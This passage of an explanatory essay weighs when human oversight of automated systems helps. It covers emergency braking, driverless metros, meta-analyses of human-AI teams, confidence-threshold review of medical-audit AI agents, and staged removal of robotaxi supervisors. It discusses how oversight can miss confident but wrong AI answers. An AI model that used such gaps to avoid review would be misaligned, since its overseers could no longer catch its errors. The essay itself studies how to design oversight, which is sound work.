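In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for a stricter American standard for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 2031. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the agency's administrator saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The tests would require cars to respond to other vehicles at up to 90 mph and to pedestrians at up to 45 mph. A road safety group called the delay unnecessary and said it endangers everyone on the road. The dispute is about how well these systems must perform, because carmakers have already fitted some version to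 nearly all new American vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

### Trains without drivers

Driverless metros have no operator on the train. Lille, in France, opened one in 1983. Paris opened a driverless line in 1998 and later converted its oldest line, which had run with drivers for more than a century. Staff in a control room still watch the network, talk to passengers and send help to a stopped train.

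Driving a train is much easier to automate than driving a car. Trains follow a track that no other traffic uses, signalling keeps them apart, and many stations have platform doors that keep people off the rails. A train that develops a fault can usually stop where it is. The main exception is a fire in a tunnel, when it is generally better to continue to the next station.

Serious accidents on these lines seem to be rare, but they include one that a driver would probably have prevented and one that a driver caused. In Yokohama in 2019, a driverless train left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors. A driver would almost certainly have noticed that the train was going the wrong way. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an empty train under manual control collided head-on with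 an automatic train full of passengers, injuring more than 200 people. Officials blamed the driver of the empty train for going the wrong way.

Two accidents are too few to show which kind is more common. Comparing accident rates on driverless and conventional lines would not show this either, because driverless lines tend to be newer and more likely to have platform doors, which save lives with or without a driver.

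### What the three cases have in common

| | Safe state | Task | Trigger | Time for a person to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | A climb away from the ground | One manoeuvre | The predicted path meets the terrain | A few seconds, and the pilot may be unconscious |
| Emergency braking | A slower or stopped car | Braking | An imminent collision | Often less than two seconds |
| Driverless metro | A stopped train, except in a fire | Driving on a closed track | A fault or a lost signal | Often enough, but the train can stop without help |

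In each case the machine has a narrow task and can reach a safer state by itself. Auto GCAS and emergency braking also act when a person has almost no time to react. But they take control for only a few seconds and leave a person in charge for the rest of the trip. Their records are good evidence for automating that one decision but much weaker evidence for removing people entirely.

Only the metros have done that, and they operate in the easiest of the three environments. A robotaxi has a far broader task and can stop safely only in some places. An airliner has no safe state in the air, so these cases offer little support for leaving one pilot alone in cruise.

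### Do people and AI do better together?

Laboratory experiments test more broadly whether adding a person improves the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. It expresses the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

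On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One research team used the same experimental design for two tasks and found that adding a person to the AI made decisions less accurate in one and more accurate in the other. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This matters for oversight because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems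 they studied.

The result has held up with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the two alone, by a somewhat larger margin than before (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

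These averages say little about rare catastrophic failures. Suppose that an AI makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, two of them catastrophic. With a person checking, there are 300 mistakes but only one catastrophe. If an ordinary mistake costs $100 and a catastrophe $1 million (all invented figures), the losses are:

AI alone: 198 × $100 + 2 × $1 million ≈ $2.02 million

AI with a person: 299 × $100 + 1 × $1 million ≈ $1.03 million

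By the usual measure, the person has reduced accuracy from 98% to 97%, yet the losses have almost halved. An experiment would probably miss this benefit. Some of those in the 2024 analysis tested as few as 15 images and others as many as 500, and even 500 decisions would most likely include no catastrophe. Vaccaro and colleagues say that including people may be worthwhile even when AI is more accurate on average, if people reduce the number of rare but very costly errors, but the experiments do not show whether they can.

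### Reviewing only part of the work

A supervisor does not have to check everything. Software agents can produce far more work than people can read, and Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve when an agent keeps asking for permission. People might therefore review better if they review fewer cases, as long as they are the right ones.

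Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agents on 750 medical audits. Each agent searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident it was. Answers above a confidence threshold would go through without review, and the rest would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole system is then:

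share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of the reviewer

Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on their own: GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. But to meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review for only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. In the half of cases where each agent was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%.

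Reviewing the cases in which the system is least confident is more efficient than reviewing cases at random. If a reviewer who is right 90% of the time checked a random half of Sonnet 5's answers, the system would be about 81% reliable. If the same reviewer checked the half in which Sonnet 5 was least confident, the system would be about 87% reliable.

The 90% reviewer accuracy is an assumption, since no clinician reviewed the cases. It also caps the system's reliability at 90%, even if the reviewer checked everything. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also calculate a break-even reviewer accuracy, the lowest at which each agent would still meet the target.

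A target of 76% is far below what a safety-critical system needs, and this method is particularly weak with rare failures because nobody sees the answer when an agent is confident and wrong. To measure how often that happens, a company would also have to check a random sample of the accepted answers. Even 300 checks without an error would be consistent with an error rate of 1%.

Having a person review the final answer may not be the best use of human oversight either. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an AI model read the records of 95 failed tasks and judged that human review could have addressed about a third of the failures but was never the most direct remedy. It found that in 72% of the failures, the agents' own records already contained evidence against the mistake, which the agents usually ignored. It judged that an independent check of that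 evidence could have addressed 74% of the failures. Nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place to test these judgements.

### Removing people in stages

An operator can usually reduce supervision in stages. It can start on limited routes with a supervisor in each vehicle, then move the supervisors to a remote centre, and then reduce their number. Each step removes a different safeguard, so each needs different evidence that it is safe.

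| Proposed step | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|
| Take the supervisor out of the vehicle | How many takeovers prevented an accident, and how many caused one |
| Rely on remote staff | Proof that vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection, and records of how often remote advice helps or harms |
| Employ fewer remote staff | Response times in a simulated citywide emergency, and random checks of decisions that vehicles made without asking |
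| Add new roads or weather | The same evidence again, collected in the new conditions |

An operator can test the break-even condition directly while supervisors are still on board. After each takeover, engineers can simulate what the vehicle would have done if the person had not intervened. Suppose supervisors cause one accident per 10 million hours. If 30 million hours pass without a takeover that prevented an accident, the rule of three puts the rate of rescues below one per 10 million hours, so the supervisors are probably doing more harm than good. Showing that the machine fails less than once per 100 million hours would take ten times as long. An operator may therefore be able to show that its supervisors are not helping long before it can show how safe the machine is.

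This shortcut has limits. At 25 mph, 30 million hours is 750 million miles, almost three times what Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The simulations depend on assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted. The comparison also treats all accidents as equally serious, so it cannot justify removing someone whose main job is to prevent a much larger disaster.

Making changes in small stages limits the damage if the evidence for them is wrong. An operator can install an update on a few vehicles first, so that a faulty update does not stop the whole fleet at once. The operator should also repeat the relevant tests after a major change. Chatrath and colleagues apply this rule to software agents, requiring an agent to qualify again whenever the agent itself, its tools or the kind of case it handles changes materially.

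Operators also need to be able to bring back human drivers after removing them. When Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes in 2026, the company could put specialists back behind the wheel because the cars still had steering wheels. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automation. Robotaxi passengers have little use for a pedal, but without one the operator could not easily bring back a safety driver.
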